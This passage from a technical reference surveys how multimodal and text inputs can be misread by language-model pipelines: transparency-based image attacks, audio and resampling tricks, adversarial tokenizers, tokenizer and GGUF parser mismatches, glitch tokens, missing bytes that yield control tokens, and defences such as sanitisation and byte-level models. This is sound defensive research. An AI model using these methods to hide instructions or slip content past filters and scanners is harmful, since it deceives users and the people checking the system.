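The grey pixel is invisible in every viewer because it takes on the background colour, but software that discards alpha still passes it to the model. The same method can hide an entire picture. As with the custom font, a person and a model receive different content from the same file.

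Of the 100 image-recognition systems that Xia and Chen examined, 98 discarded the alpha channel. The exceptions were Google's Bard, which added a black background, and Google Cloud Vision, which added a white one. In their examples, ChatGPT read a speed limit of 75 on a sign that people saw as 20, and Amazon Rekognition identified a picture of Joe Biden as Barack Obama with 99.9% confidence. In a separate test, all 20 people saw the intended harmless pictures and noticed nothing unusual.

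Xia and Chen report a success rate of 100%. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the systems that discarded the alpha channel received a clear picture of something else and described it correctly. Their survey dates from around the start of 2024, so it doesn't establish how current assistants handle transparency.

The attack works only on the grey parts of an image, because a single alpha value can't change the proportions of red, green and blue. An image made for a white background may show traces of the hidden picture on a grey background. Google, Amazon and Microsoft told Xia and Chen that they were working on the problem, and Microsoft considered the report for a bug bounty award.

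Related papers describe the same weakness in other settings. *Transparency Attacks* (2024) shows an image that people see as an aeroplane and the model identifies as a pram. In *Exploiting Alpha Transparency In Language And Vision-Based AI Systems* (2024), GPT-4 Vision described a falling share price where people saw a rising one, which could mislead an analyst who relied on the description. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2025) extends the attack to video.

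### Image placeholders in text

Chat templates commonly mark a picture's place in the prompt with a reserved placeholder token, which the server replaces with the picture's vectors. If the tokenizer converts typed names into reserved tokens, as it can with forged role markers, a user may be able to add a placeholder without adding a picture.

The template and the code that inserts pictures would then count different numbers of pictures in the prompt. A server that checks for a mismatch would reject the request, but one that doesn't might insert a picture in the wrong place or crash. Encoding outside text separately, as Zhan and colleagues propose for role markers, should also prevent this if it covers image and audio placeholders.

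### Four ways to misread a sound

To play uncompressed audio correctly, a program needs the number of samples (loudness values) per second, the format of each sample, the number of channels, and the byte order. A WAV file has a header that describes its audio, but raw audio has no header, so the program must get these settings from elsewhere.

| Property | Two readings | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sample rate | 48,000 or 16,000 samples per second | the lower rate makes the sound three times as long and much deeper |
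| Sample format | 16-bit or 8-bit numbers | 8-bit reading produces noise of twice the length |
| Byte order | 00 10 as 16 or as 4,096 | a quiet sound becomes loud noise |
| Channels | left 0.5 and right −0.5, averaged or left only | averaging gives silence, while the left channel alone gives 0.5 |

Audio read in the wrong format or byte order usually sounds wrong, much as a model with byte-reversed weights produces nonsense. Differences in channel mixing are harder to notice because each mix can be a normal recording. If the two channels carry opposite waves, someone with headphones hears the sound, but a program that averages the channels cancels it out.

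Ordinary mixing can also harm speech recognition. *Enhanced Robot Speech Recognition Using Biomimetic Binaural Sound Source Localization* (2019) compared a robot's left microphone, its right microphone and the average of both. Averaging mixed the noisier channel into the clearer one, so a single well-placed microphone could give much better recognition. *Speaker Diarization and Identification from Single-Channel Classroom Audio Recording Using Virtual Microphones* (2022) describes removing the right channel because mixing would have destroyed information about where the speakers were. Averaging two channels and keeping only one both produce a file that would be labeled "mono".

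Film and television audio often has six channels, which gives systems more ways to interpret it differently. In a standard conversion to stereo, the left output is the left channel plus 0.707 times the centre and 0.707 times the left rear channel. Bidner et al. (2022), in *Deploying Enhanced Speech Feature Decreased Audio Complaints at SVT Play VOD Service*, used different weights to make dialogue clearer for viewers of a Swedish streaming service. Their filter assumes a standard channel order, so it could emphasise the wrong sound in a file with a different order.

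### Resampling and hidden commands

Changing the sample rate is the audio counterpart of resizing a picture. A recording can represent only frequencies below half its sample rate. Suppose that a program converts audio from 48,000 to 16,000 samples per second by keeping every third sample. A tone of 15,000 Hz is above the new limit of 8,000 Hz, and its remaining samples are exactly those of a 1,000 Hz tone:

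16,000 − 15,000 = 1,000

A program that filters out high frequencies first would instead produce silence. *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech recognition, includes such a filter among the usual steps. A correctly applied filter should prevent this error.

The best-known audio attacks exploit a difference between how people and machines hear. Xiao and colleagues cite DolphinAttack, in which researchers used ultrasound to send commands to voice assistants, including Siri and Google Now. The devices' microphones picked up the commands, which people couldn't hear, so the attack didn't need two programs to read the same file differently.

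Another method removes the parts of a speech recording that people rely on but a recogniser doesn't use. Its inventors claimed that no listener understood the result. *Can you hear me now?* (2020) challenges that kind of claim with more sensitive listening tests, because people may understand part of a recording even if they can't write it down.

Attacks on audio conversion in current assistants are still largely a proposal. Trail of Bits suggests studying voice AI next, and the abstract of Black Hat Europe's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025) lists audio transformations as another route for prompt injection, but neither reports a result for audio.

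### Learned tokenizers can fail without any disagreement

Some multimodal models turn pictures into tokens with ids, as they do with text. An encoder converts each part of the picture into a vector, and the tokenizer replaces that vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list called a codebook. This replacement is called quantisation.

A codebook with only two entries, 0 and 1, illustrates the weakness. The tokenizer replaces each value with the nearer entry, so a tiny change near the boundary, from 0.49 to 0.51, changes the token from 0 to 1. A change ten times as large, from 0.10 to 0.30, leaves the token at 0.

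Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, altered pictures to change the vectors and thus the tokens. The attack disrupted classification, image search and captioning, and didn't need to be designed for a particular task. As a defence, they retrained the tokenizers on altered pictures and left the rest of each system unchanged. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026) extends this research to medical images, with attacks that target the boundaries between codebook entries.

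*Q-MLLM* (2025) instead presents quantisation as a defence. Attackers often refine an adversarial image through many tiny changes, but in the paper's tests these almost never moved a vector to another codebook entry. Quantisation also blocked the calculation attackers normally use to choose the next change. These results are compatible with those of Bhagwatkar and colleagues, who attack the vectors before quantisation, where that obstacle doesn't apply.

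These attacks differ from the scaling and transparency attacks because they change the picture itself and work with a single tokenizer. Even if every program decoded and resized the file identically, the model could still receive the wrong tokens. Audio tokenizers that use codebooks have similar boundaries, but these three studies tested only images.

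## What if two copies of a tokenizer disagree, or its vocabulary is faulty?

Two programs can load the same vocabulary and still split a text differently, because a tokenizer also depends on its code, settings and merge list. The vocabulary can contain tokens that the model never learned, or lack bytes that users may send. Most known cases were accidents that only made a model's answers worse, but a few could help an attacker.

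### One name, several behaviours

SentencePiece and Hugging Face's Python tokenizer apply merges differently but agree on any merge list learned from text. Berglund and van der Merwe prove that the two can diverge only if a merge creates a piece that a higher-ranked merge uses. This never happens in a learned list, because the merge that creates a piece always ranks above the merges that use it. Anyone who edits a merge list can check it for this ordering, in time that grows at most with the square of the list's length.

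The proof covers only the merging. Tokenizers also differ in the steps around it, and Hugging Face often offers a "fast" and a "slow" version of the same tokenizer. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo describe several such faults. StableLM 2 should give every digit its own token, but the vocabulary it took from OpenAI also contains multi-digit tokens. A configuration error made its tokenizer produce these tokens, which the model had never learned. Disabling the slow version fixed this. Yi, a Chinese model, had the opposite problem. Its fast version split HTML tags that had their own tokens, and Yi's developers advised people not to use that version.

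Updates can also cause a mismatch, because a developer can train a model with one version of a tokenizer and run it with another that splits the same text differently. OLMo's vocabulary has more than 200 tokens that its tokenizer can't produce. They stand for combinations of spaces and line breaks, yet many of them seem to have occurred in the training data. Land and Bartolo trace part of this to a change in version 0.14 of Hugging Face's tokenizer library.

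### Llama 3 with the wrong splitting rules

The best-documented case involves llama.cpp and Llama 3 in 2024. llama.cpp keeps pre-tokenization rules for different models in its own code and uses a label in the GGUF file to choose among them. Many converted Llama 3 files had no label, as smcleod noted in *Have these quants had their pre-tokenizer fixed?*, a discussion on Hugging Face. When the label is missing, the code that ink-splatters reproduced in *llama.cpp choosing BPE pre-tokenizer logic* prints the warning "GENERATION QUALITY WILL BE DEGRADED!" and uses default rules, so the model still runs.

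Llama 3's own rule, which appears in a copy of llama.cpp's *llama-vocab.cpp*, cuts numbers into groups of at most three digits before any merging. Users of llama.cpp therefore tested converted files by asking for 3333 + 777. The number 3333 shows what can go wrong if a program leaves out the limit:

| Step | With the three-digit limit | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-tokenization | 333 and 3, kept apart | 3333 |
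| Merge 3 + 3 wherever it fits | 33 · 3 and 3 | 33 · 33 |
| Merge 33 + 3 | 333 and 3 | does not fit |
| Tokens | 333 · 3 | 33 · 33 |

The vocabulary and the merges are the same in both columns. The second column stops at 33 · 33 because training with the three-digit limit never creates a four-digit token.

It is unclear how much this harmed the answers. In *GGUF files have tokenizer issues*, JohannesGaessler reported degraded results from one collection of files but gave no measurements. In *Anyone experiences quality degrade for math question?*, another user got 11110, the correct answer to 3333 + 7777, instead of 4110 for the test sum. This user later pointed to the chat template, so the splitting rules may not have caused the error. A reply to a later report, *llama 3 bug found with gguf losing data*, linked to a post whose title indicated that there was probably no tokenizer problem.

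Choosing the right rules did not remove every difference. In *llama : lookup word in vocab before doing BPE merges*, Fei and Gerganov changed how llama.cpp tokenizes text for the Llama 3 and DBRX models. If a whole stretch of text is in the vocabulary, the program now uses that token, even if the merges would have split the text differently.

The label was also missing in models other than Llama 3. In *fix*, a proposed change to the conversion scripts for BitNet models, raphaelbgr describes the same warning together with "degraded or incoherent output".

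These were reliability failures with no attacker involved, but they could still affect safety if a company tests the original model and then deploys a converted copy. A model's ability to refuse seems to depend more on familiar tokens than its ability to understand does. A copy with the wrong splitting rules might therefore refuse less often than the original, though none of these reports measured this.

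### Changing the merge list

Someone who edits the merge list on purpose can change how a tokenizer splits text without touching the vocabulary. The toy list of four merges from the start of this reference shows how:

| Priority | Original list | Edited list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + b → ab | a + b → ab |
| 2 | a + bc → abc | a + bc → abc |
| 3 | b + c → bc | b + c → bc |
| 4 | ab + c → abc | deleted |
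| Result for "abc" | abc | ab · c |

The token "abc" is still in the vocabulary as the product of merge 2, but merge 1 always uses up the "a" first. A check that compares only the vocabularies would find no difference.

Sawada and Goyal (2025), in *Train It and Forget It*, measured what such changes do to Qwen-2-7B. They were partly interested in whether a malicious insider could sabotage a model this way. In one test they deleted 149,802 merges at random, about 99% of the list, and in another they shuffled the order of the merges. They changed only how the tokenizer split the prompts, and the model could still write its answers with the full vocabulary. All the scores below are better when higher:

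| Merge list | ARC (science questions) | MMLU (exam questions) | German to English | Czech to English | Open-ended text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.869 | 0.656 | 0.502 | 0.685 | 0.904 |
| 99% deleted | 0.860 | 0.628 | 0.483 | 0.531 | 0.170 |
| Shuffled | 0.853 | 0.617 | 0.478 | 0.633 | 0.245 |
| None, single characters | 0.860 | 0.624 | 0.479 | 0.520 | 0.399 |

The last column measures how closely the model's continuations of scientific papers resemble human writing. That score collapsed, while the multiple-choice scores fell by less than four percentage points, so a company that checked a damaged copy only with multiple-choice tests might not notice the damage. Milder damage is even harder to detect, since deleting more than 100,000 merges left performance fairly stable.

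Sawada and Goyal also tried two methods that need no merge list. One takes the longest token that matches the start of the text, then repeats this with the rest. The other finds the split with the fewest tokens. In their illustration, the standard method splits "quantize" into qu · an · tize. The split with the fewest tokens is quant · ize. Both methods changed performance very little, and sometimes improved it. So a different split may do little harm if it keeps the tokens long.

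They recommend such methods partly because a merge list can reveal what data a developer used to train the tokenizer. Dropping the list would also prevent an insider from reordering it. But switching methods creates a second tokenizer that has the same name and vocabulary as the original but splits some text differently. The chat template often ships with the tokenizer, so anyone who can edit the merge list may also be able to change how the model distinguishes a user's message from a tool result.

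### Two readings of a model file's metadata

A GGUF file stores its settings as pairs of names and values. In *Proof of Concept*, a repository on Hugging Face, one person claims that llama.cpp and the *gguf* Python package can read different values for the same setting from the same file. The repository contains test files and scripts but no confirmation from llama.cpp's developers.

The claimed cause is that llama.cpp compares names in two ways. GGUF records the length of each name, so a name may contain a zero byte. When llama.cpp checks for duplicates, it compares the full names. When it later looks up certain settings, it uses C string comparison, which treats a zero byte as the end of the text. Two names that differ only after a zero byte therefore pass the duplicate check, but the lookup treats them as the same name and takes whichever value comes first. The Python package compares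 full names throughout.

One setting in the test is the alignment. The weights start at the next position in the file that is a multiple of it. If the metadata ended at byte 200, the weights would start at byte 224 with an alignment of 32, and at byte 4,096 with an alignment of 4,096. According to *Proof of Concept*, llama.cpp used 32 and the Python package used 4,096, so they read different data from the same file. When the two settings appeared in the opposite order, both programs used 4,096. A second file made them disagree about the model's architecture.

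If the claim is correct, this mismatch would be more useful to an attacker than a reversed byte order, because both programs read the file without reporting an error. A security scanner that relied on the Python package could inspect harmless weights while llama.cpp loaded different ones. The test files contain only a few numbers, so they show that the two programs read the same file differently, but they don't demonstrate a working attack on a scanner.

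Other flaws in the same code have formal vulnerability records. OSV's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) describes an integer overflow in how llama.cpp calculates the size of the weights in a GGUF file. The overflow let a crafted file get past a memory check. The record rates the flaw's severity at 7.8 out of 10, and version b7824 fixed it.

### Tokens that a model never learned

A tokenizer can also work as designed and still produce tokens the model can't handle. Developers usually train the tokenizer first, on a smaller set of text than the model. A string that is common in the tokenizer's training text but rare in the model's gets a token that the model is rarely trained on. Rumbelow and Watkins described such "glitch tokens" in 2023. The best-known is "SolidGoldMagikarp", and others are pieces of usernames. A model that receives one may produce a made-up answer or garbled text.

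Earlier searches for these tokens had no reliable automatic method. Land and Bartolo developed one that looks for signs of missing training in the model's weights. Many models have two vectors for each token, an input vector for reading it and an output vector for predicting it. If a token never occurs in the training data, only weight decay changes its input vector. Weight decay is a common technique that shrinks weights a little at each step, so the vector ends up unusually short.

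Some models use one table for both purposes, so the method needs a second sign. At every step, training lowers the scores of all the tokens that would have been wrong, which pushes the output vectors of unused tokens in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the vectors of tokens they know to be unused, such as reserved placeholders, and call the result u. For a token with output vector e, they calculate

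distance = 1 − (e · u) / (|e| |u|)

A distance near 0 means the token's vector points the same way as those of the unused tokens. They then ask the model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of tokens, and confirm a token as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1% in every prompt. To check the 2% cut-off, they also tested all of OLMo's suitable tokens. This took about 50 times as many tests and found 191 under-trained tokens, less than 10% more than testing only the top 2%.

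They confirmed under-trained tokens in every model they tested:

| Model | Tokenizer | Tokens tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2's | 999 | 49 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2's | 999 | 103 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | its own | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's | 993 | 178 |
| Llama 3 8B | OpenAI's, extended | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | OpenAI's, extended | 2,966 | 2,450 |

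GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same data, has very few under-trained tokens. OLMo uses the same tokenizer with different training data and has almost 18 times as many. Likewise, "SolidGoldMagikarp" is under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2 but is not among the confirmed tokens in GPT-2. Typically, 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary is under-trained. The true share is probably higher for Qwen1.5, because 83% of the tokens tested failed, and many below the 2% cut-off might have failed too.

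A single document can create a bad token. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, an open model for programming, to one file that repeated placeholder text to show how long a variable name can be. In Cohere's Command R, they found tokens made from the English flag and invisible tag characters. These came from software that converted flag images in Wikipedia pages to emoji. This supports the suspicion that training data has contained tag characters, at least for this model.

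The method needs access to a model's weights, but the results can also guide tests of closed models. All the OpenAI models before GPT-4o failed on many of the tokens that were under-trained in open models with the same tokenizer. Some candidates from Claude 2's tokenizer caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none did in Claude 3, which seems to use a different tokenizer. One Chinese character appeared to make GPT-4o end its text. Land and Bartolo warn that under-trained tokens might help people get past a model's safeguards.

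An ordinary user can type these strings, and so can whoever writes a web page that an agent reads. An attacker might therefore use them to disrupt a system, as with the improbable pairs of incomplete tokens. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and newer vocabularies may have fewer faults. But Alqahtani and colleagues wrote in 2026 that developers still often overlook under-trained tokens when they evaluate a tokenizer.

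### Missing bytes

A vocabulary can also lack a byte. StarCoder2's tokenizer has no token for the byte F1, and Land and Bartolo found that it replaces this byte with the control token that marks the end of a document. Developers might easily miss the gap, because ordinary text never contains F1. UTF-8 uses it only as the first byte of code points U+40000 to U+7FFFF, and Unicode has not assigned any characters there.

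These code points are still valid in UTF-8, so a check for ill-formed text would let them through. Someone who sends one could put a real end-of-text token into the model's input without typing its name, so a filter that searches for the name would miss it. This breaks the rule that text from outside must never produce a control token. Land and Bartolo report only the replacement, so it is unknown how StarCoder2 would treat the text that follows.

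The three faulty tokenizers in *TokEval* have tokens for only 224 of the 256 byte values, and they delete the other bytes instead of replacing them. UTF-8 never uses 13 byte values, so at least 19 of the 32 without tokens can occur in valid text. One is the opening brace, {, which many programming languages use to start a block of code. A model with one of these tokenizers would receive a program without its opening braces, with no warning to the user or the model. Deleting bytes can also defeat an earlier filter, as in the "deXlete" example.

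The fault even made the models look better. Clara Meister, who developed the suite, scored models by how many bits they needed to predict each byte of code, where lower is better. The missing bytes include the carriage return, an old line-ending character that occurred in about 3% of the test documents and in none of the 10,001 training documents she sampled. Models with a complete set of bytes had to predict a character they had never seen, while the faulty tokenizers removed it before scoring. One of the three configurations scored 0.371 with the fault and 0.399 after she retrained it with all 256 bytes. She had trained some of the models before she noticed the missing bytes.

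## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Many of the attacks on text succeeded because one program checked a different version of the text from the one another program used. The basic defence is to decode the bytes once, reject or mark anything ill-formed, and give the same result to the filter and the model. Developers can also train a model to handle text that is split into tokens in unusual ways, or build one that reads bytes without a fixed tokenizer.

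### One message, one interpretation

Suppose an assistant receives an email about an invoice. The email contains several oddities, some accidental and some planted. The table follows it through six steps:

| Step | What it handles in the email | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Decode once as UTF-8 and mark bad bytes | a stray byte E9 in "café", which becomes U+FFFD | text that somebody already misread, such as "cafÃ©" |
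| Remove tag characters | a hidden sentence in tag letters | a zero-width space inside "invoice" |
| Normalise with NFC | an "e" and a separate accent, which become "é" | full-width digits in "２００" |
| Flag words that mix alphabets | a Cyrillic "а" in "bank" | a word written entirely in look-alike letters |
| Run the content filter | a visible phrase on its list | the same request in other words |
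| Encode the email separately from the template | the name of a control token, which becomes ordinary tokens | an imitation that the model still takes for a boundary |

The first step should decode the whole message at once, because decoding it in pieces can change the text. Rejecting invalid input suits a payment record, where a wrong guess could cost money. For an email with one invalid byte, marking the byte makes more sense, because the message is usually still worth reading.

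The order of the other steps matters too. The software removes characters before the filter runs, so the filter receives "delete" instead of "deXlete" and can catch it. Removal also has to come before normalisation, because a tag character between an "e" and its accent stops NFC from combining them.

Every later component must then use the cleaned text. If the assistant can fetch the original email through a tool, the model may still receive the hidden sentence. The filter and the model may also split identical text into different tokens, which is how the small changes in *TokenBreak* misled filters. A filter that shares the model's tokenizer would avoid that mismatch.

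None of these steps removes a visible, politely worded request to send the invoice to a stranger. After them, everyone reads the same email, but the model may still obey the request. Role probes could help only if the model mistakes the request for one from the user.

### What normalisation changes

NFC and NFKC follow fixed lists of replacements, and leave any character without an entry alone:

| Input | Code points | NFC | NFKC |
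|---|---|---|---|
| e with a separate accent | U+0065, U+0301 | é | é |
| Full-width 2 | U+FF12 | unchanged | 2 |
| Joined letters ﬁ | U+FB01 | unchanged | fi |
| Superscript 2 | U+00B2 | unchanged | 2 |
| Cyrillic а | U+0430 | unchanged | unchanged |
| Zero-width space | U+200B | unchanged | unchanged |
| Tag letter g | U+E0067 | unchanged | unchanged |

Neither form defends against invisible text or merges look-alike letters from different alphabets. NFC is fairly safe for ordinary writing, though it replaces some variant Chinese characters that people use in names. For example, it changes U+FA19 to the more common U+795E.

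NFKC does much more damage. It turns 2², which is 4, into 22, and 1½ into 11⁄2, which reads as eleven halves. In a physics text, a bold **v** for a vector and a plain v for its length may be separate code points, and NFKC makes them the same letter. It can also break program code by turning a line that replaces every "²" with "^2" into one that replaces every "2" with "^2".

NFKC can also create the characters that a check was meant to catch. It turns a full-width "＜" into the ordinary "<", which appears in the names of many control tokens. Applying NFKC after checking for those names repeats the mistake that made Windows' Best-Fit conversion exploitable.

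A program can find look-alike words using the Unicode Consortium's list of confusable characters. It converts two words to a common form and compares the results, so "bank" spelled with a Cyrillic letter matches the ordinary word. The converted text is suitable only for comparison, because the conversion would garble a Russian email.

A rule against mixed alphabets is simpler but raises false alarms on scientific terms such as "β-carotene". Applying NFKC first can cause more false alarms. The micro sign in "µm" belongs to no particular alphabet, but NFKC replaces it with the Greek letter mu, so the unit then mixes Greek and Latin.

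### Removing invisible characters

Tag characters are the easiest to remove because they are now needed only for three flag emoji. Removing them turns those emoji into plain black flags in the model's input, which AWS considers acceptable for most business uses. A more careful filter could keep tag sequences that follow a black flag and spell one of the three known codes, and remove all others.

Joiners need more care, because deleting them all would introduce spelling errors and sometimes change the meaning. The Persian for "a letter" (*nāme'i*) and "names of" (*nāmhāye*) can have the same six letters and differ only by a zero-width non-joiner after the fourth. The usual Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka" contains a zero-width joiner. A filter could allow single joiners where the script uses them and flag long runs, which ordinary writing doesn't need.

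Even the simple filter for tag characters can fail. AWS analysed a Java function that people often recommend online. In Java's UTF-16 text, each tag character consists of two halves. If a complete tag character sits between two loose halves, the function removes it, and the loose halves join to form a new one. AWS recommends repeating the removal until nothing changes and also deleting loose halves. Python doesn't need the repetition, because its strings hold whole code points.

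The Java code that AWS offers instead deletes some visible characters, because it checks only the last 16 bits of each code point when it looks for loose halves. It therefore treats the rare Chinese character U+2D800 as the half D800 and deletes it. It also deletes 2,047 other Chinese characters and Sutton SignWriting, a script for sign languages.

AWS also describes how to use its content filter, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, which can block such messages but can't clean them. One of the two rules it suggests comes with five examples of tag characters in UTF-16, but all five are variation selectors. The first, DB40 DD41, encodes U+E0141, while the tag letter "A" is DB40 DC41.

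Cisco offers a detection rule that triggers on more than ten matching characters. The threshold prevents a single flag emoji from setting off an alarm, but two Welsh flags contain twelve tag characters and still trigger the rule. It also misses a phishing email with one tag character in each of ten words, the pattern that Microsoft found in 2026.

Neither company measures how often its filter damages or blocks ordinary messages. AWS tells customers to test the blocking rules on their own traffic, which is sensible because the rate depends on who writes to them. A filter that removes joiners would damage far more messages at a Persian newspaper than at an American bank. Cisco adds that removing tag characters does not stop other disguises, such as instructions written in Base64, which represents data as ordinary letters and digits.

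### Training on varied tokenizations

Cleaning the text doesn't protect a service that accepts token ids, because the attacker can split harmless-looking text into tokens in an unusual way. Developers can try to make the model less sensitive to the split by training it on text split in several different ways.

The idea predates the attacks, as Kudo proposed subword regularisation for machine translation in 2018. It trains a model on different valid splits of the same text so that the model doesn't depend on any single split. BPE-dropout, from 2020, varies the splits by skipping merges at random. With the four-merge toy list, "abc" normally becomes one token, but skipping the last merge gives ab · c, and skipping the first two gives a · bc.

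These methods were meant to help with rare words and small languages. *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which a related method improved results on the multilingual benchmark XTREME by up to 2.5 points.

Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, tested whether such training also protects against hostile splits. They started from StochasTok, which repeatedly splits a random token into two but can't produce every possible split. If the vocabulary contains "revolution", "re", "vol" and "ution" but neither "revol" nor "volution", no series of two-way splits leads to re · vol · ution. Their own method, Uniform-K, is equally likely to pick any split at a given distance from the canonical one, including those that cross the usual token boundaries.

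They fine-tuned a Llama model with about one billion parameters on questions about the letters in words, then measured its accuracy with the usual tokens and with random splits:

| Splits in the fine-tuning data | Accuracy with usual tokens | Change with random splits, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical only | 94.0% | −29.8 |
| StochasTok, one extra split per ten tokens | 94.8% | −11.7 |
| Uniform-K, similar amount | 93.8% | −4.8 |
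| StochasTok, one extra split per token | 95.0% | −0.3 |
| Uniform-K, similar amount | 94.8% | +2.8 |

The gain in the last row probably comes from the task, since smaller tokens make it easier to find letters. Random splits are also a mild test. When Steger and colleagues used Geh and colleagues' search method to find the most damaging splits, accuracy fell to 6.1% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 69.6% with Uniform-K fine-tuning.

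Changing only the prompt helped less. A larger Llama model received ten worked examples before each question. When the question was split into tokens at random, the model's accuracy on the letter task was 70.3% with canonical tokens in the examples and about 81% with varied tokens. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, switching from canonical to varied tokens in the examples raised accuracy from 71.3% to between 73.7% and 75.2%.

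Steger and colleagues also derive an upper bound on how far an attacker can move the output of a simplified, one-layer transformer. The bound grows with the square root of the number of tokens that differ from the original split. It doesn't prove that varied training helps. Their measurements support that claim more directly, because different splits of the same token had more similar vectors after such training.

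The finished model takes no more compute to run. Training can take more, because each extra split adds a token, and splitting every token once doubles the length of the text. Varied training can also make a model slightly worse at predicting text in its usual tokens. In *Nested Byte-Level Vocabularies Are Cheap to Deploy and Expensive to Share* (2026), prediction was 1.40% worse with BPE-dropout and 3.44% worse when one model was trained with several vocabulary sizes. But when the vocabulary shrank to 2,048 entries, the model trained with several sizes predicted best, needing 1.46 bits per byte, compared with 1.93 after BPE-dropout and 2.37 after ordinary training.

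Fine-tuning with varied splits therefore looks like an improvement that takes few resources for models that answer questions, but it may not restore refusals. Steger and colleagues measured correct answers, whereas Geh and colleagues attacked refusals. Li and colleagues found that extra training against altered spelling didn't reliably restore refusals, but their result doesn't rule out a repair for unusual splits of unchanged text.

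### From bytes to patches

A fixed vocabulary makes models fragile to typing errors. According to *TokSuite* (2025), the tokenizer of mBERT, a multilingual model, keeps "doctor" as one token but splits the misspelling "doctro" into "doc" and "tro". *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) found that replacing single characters changed a token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as deleting words. With such errors in the text, a model that reads characters kept 70% of its performance on a sentence-comparison test, while three models with subword tokens kept 49% to 55%.

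A further step is to use a model that reads bytes instead of tokens. *Beyond Perplexity* (Moon, Oba and colleagues, 2026) credits ByT5 with showing in 2022 that such a model could match a token-based one and tolerate noise better. The drawback is that a text has at least four times as many bytes as tokens on average, and a plain transformer does the same amount of computation for each.

Newer designs therefore group bytes into patches. In the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), as *KazByte* (2026) summarises it, a small encoder turns the bytes into patches, a large transformer processes the patches, and a small decoder predicts the next byte. The large network runs once per patch, so longer patches save computation. The designs differ mainly in how they place the boundaries:

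| Model | Where a new patch starts |
|---|---|
| SpaceByte | at spaces and similar characters |
| BLT | where a small model finds the next byte hard to predict |
| H-Net | where the network's internal values change sharply from one byte to the next |
| Bolmo | where a predictor expects a token of the original tokenizer to have ended |

BLT measures difficulty by entropy. If p(v) is the probability that the next byte is v, the entropy is

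H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

The entropy H is 1 bit when two next bytes are equally likely and 0 when the next byte is certain. BLT starts a new patch when H exceeds a threshold, so it tends to start one at the beginning of a word and keep predictable word endings in one patch.

H-Net learns its boundaries together with the rest of the network. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, compute a boundary score from two vectors, q for the current byte and k for the one before:

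p = ½ (1 − cos(q, k))

The score is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions. A score of at least 0.5 starts a new patch. On English text, the boundaries mostly fall at spaces, and H-Net often still separates two words when the space between them is missing.

### How much sturdier are byte models?

Both teams tested their models on HellaSwag, a benchmark with four possible answers per question, and altered the text by deleting or repeating characters and changing capitals. Since guessing gives 25%, the last column shows how much of the accuracy above that level survived:

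| Model | Input | Clean text | Altered text | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 1 trillion tokens of training | tokens | 79.1% | 56.9% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 16 trillion tokens | tokens | 80.7% | 64.3% | 71% |
| BLT 8B, same data as the first model | bytes | 80.6% | 65.1% | 72% |
| Transformer, 1.3 billion parameters | tokens | 58.0% | 32.3% | 22% |
| H-Net, 1.6 billion parameters | bytes | 62.2% | 40.9% | 43% |

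*Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) prints an average of 64.3% for BLT on altered text, but the five scores behind it average 65.1%.

With the same training data or computation, the byte models did clearly better. But in the second row, a model with tokens reached almost the same robustness with 16 times the data, which weakens the case for byte models. More data didn't help with spelling, however. On CUTE, a test of character-level tasks, BLT scored 54.1%, Llama 3 scored 27.5% and Llama 3.1 scored 20.0%. BLT was worse at some tasks with whole words, such as deleting a word from a sentence (56.1%, compared with 75.5% for Llama 3).

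The alterations were random, so the tests don't show how well byte models resist an attacker who searches for the most damaging one. The gains were also uneven. When every letter was capitalized and followed by a space, H-Net scored 31.1% and the ordinary transformer 31.6%.

### What byte models cost

With patches of 8 bytes, BLT needs nearly 50% fewer calculations to run than a model using Llama 3's tokens, which average 4.4 bytes. But Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Bolmo* that the number of calculations predicted actual speed poorly, because hardware performs some kinds of calculation much faster than others.

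They built Bolmo by converting Olmo 3, an open model with tokens. The conversion used 39.3 billion tokens of text, less than 1% of a typical training run, so a developer doesn't have to start from scratch. Their results allow a direct comparison:

| Measure | Olmo 3 7B (tokens) | Bolmo 7B (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing speed | about 150 bytes per second | about 125 bytes per second |
| Time to read 72,000 bytes | about 0.8 seconds | about 1 second |
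| Maths | 55.3% | 48.9% |
| Code | 39.5% | 40.7% |
| Character-level tasks | 56.0% | 75.1% |

Bolmo would become faster than Olmo 3 at about 6.6 bytes per patch, but longer patches lower its accuracy somewhat. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the remaining accuracy gap to the extra training rather than to the use of bytes. They also added training data for character-level tasks, which explains part of Bolmo's gain on those tasks. The speeds are for a single user, and serving many users at once needs further work because patches vary in length.

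As of December 2025, all leading language models reportedly still used subword tokens. Research on byte-level models has continued at small scale. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) reports better accuracy and robustness than earlier byte models, but its largest model has 1.3 billion parameters.

### Patch boundaries bring back part of the problem

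A byte model has no subword splits for an attacker to choose, but its answers still depend on where the patches begin. *Easy to anticipate, hard to compute* (2026) demonstrates this on the calculations in solutions to school maths problems. The test used a version of BLT with one billion parameters, and most runs allowed patches to start at only 10% of the bytes:

| Rule for starting a patch | Bytes that start a patch | Results exactly right |
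|---|---|---|
| High entropy | 10% | 19.0% |
| After each equals sign | 10% | 51.8% |
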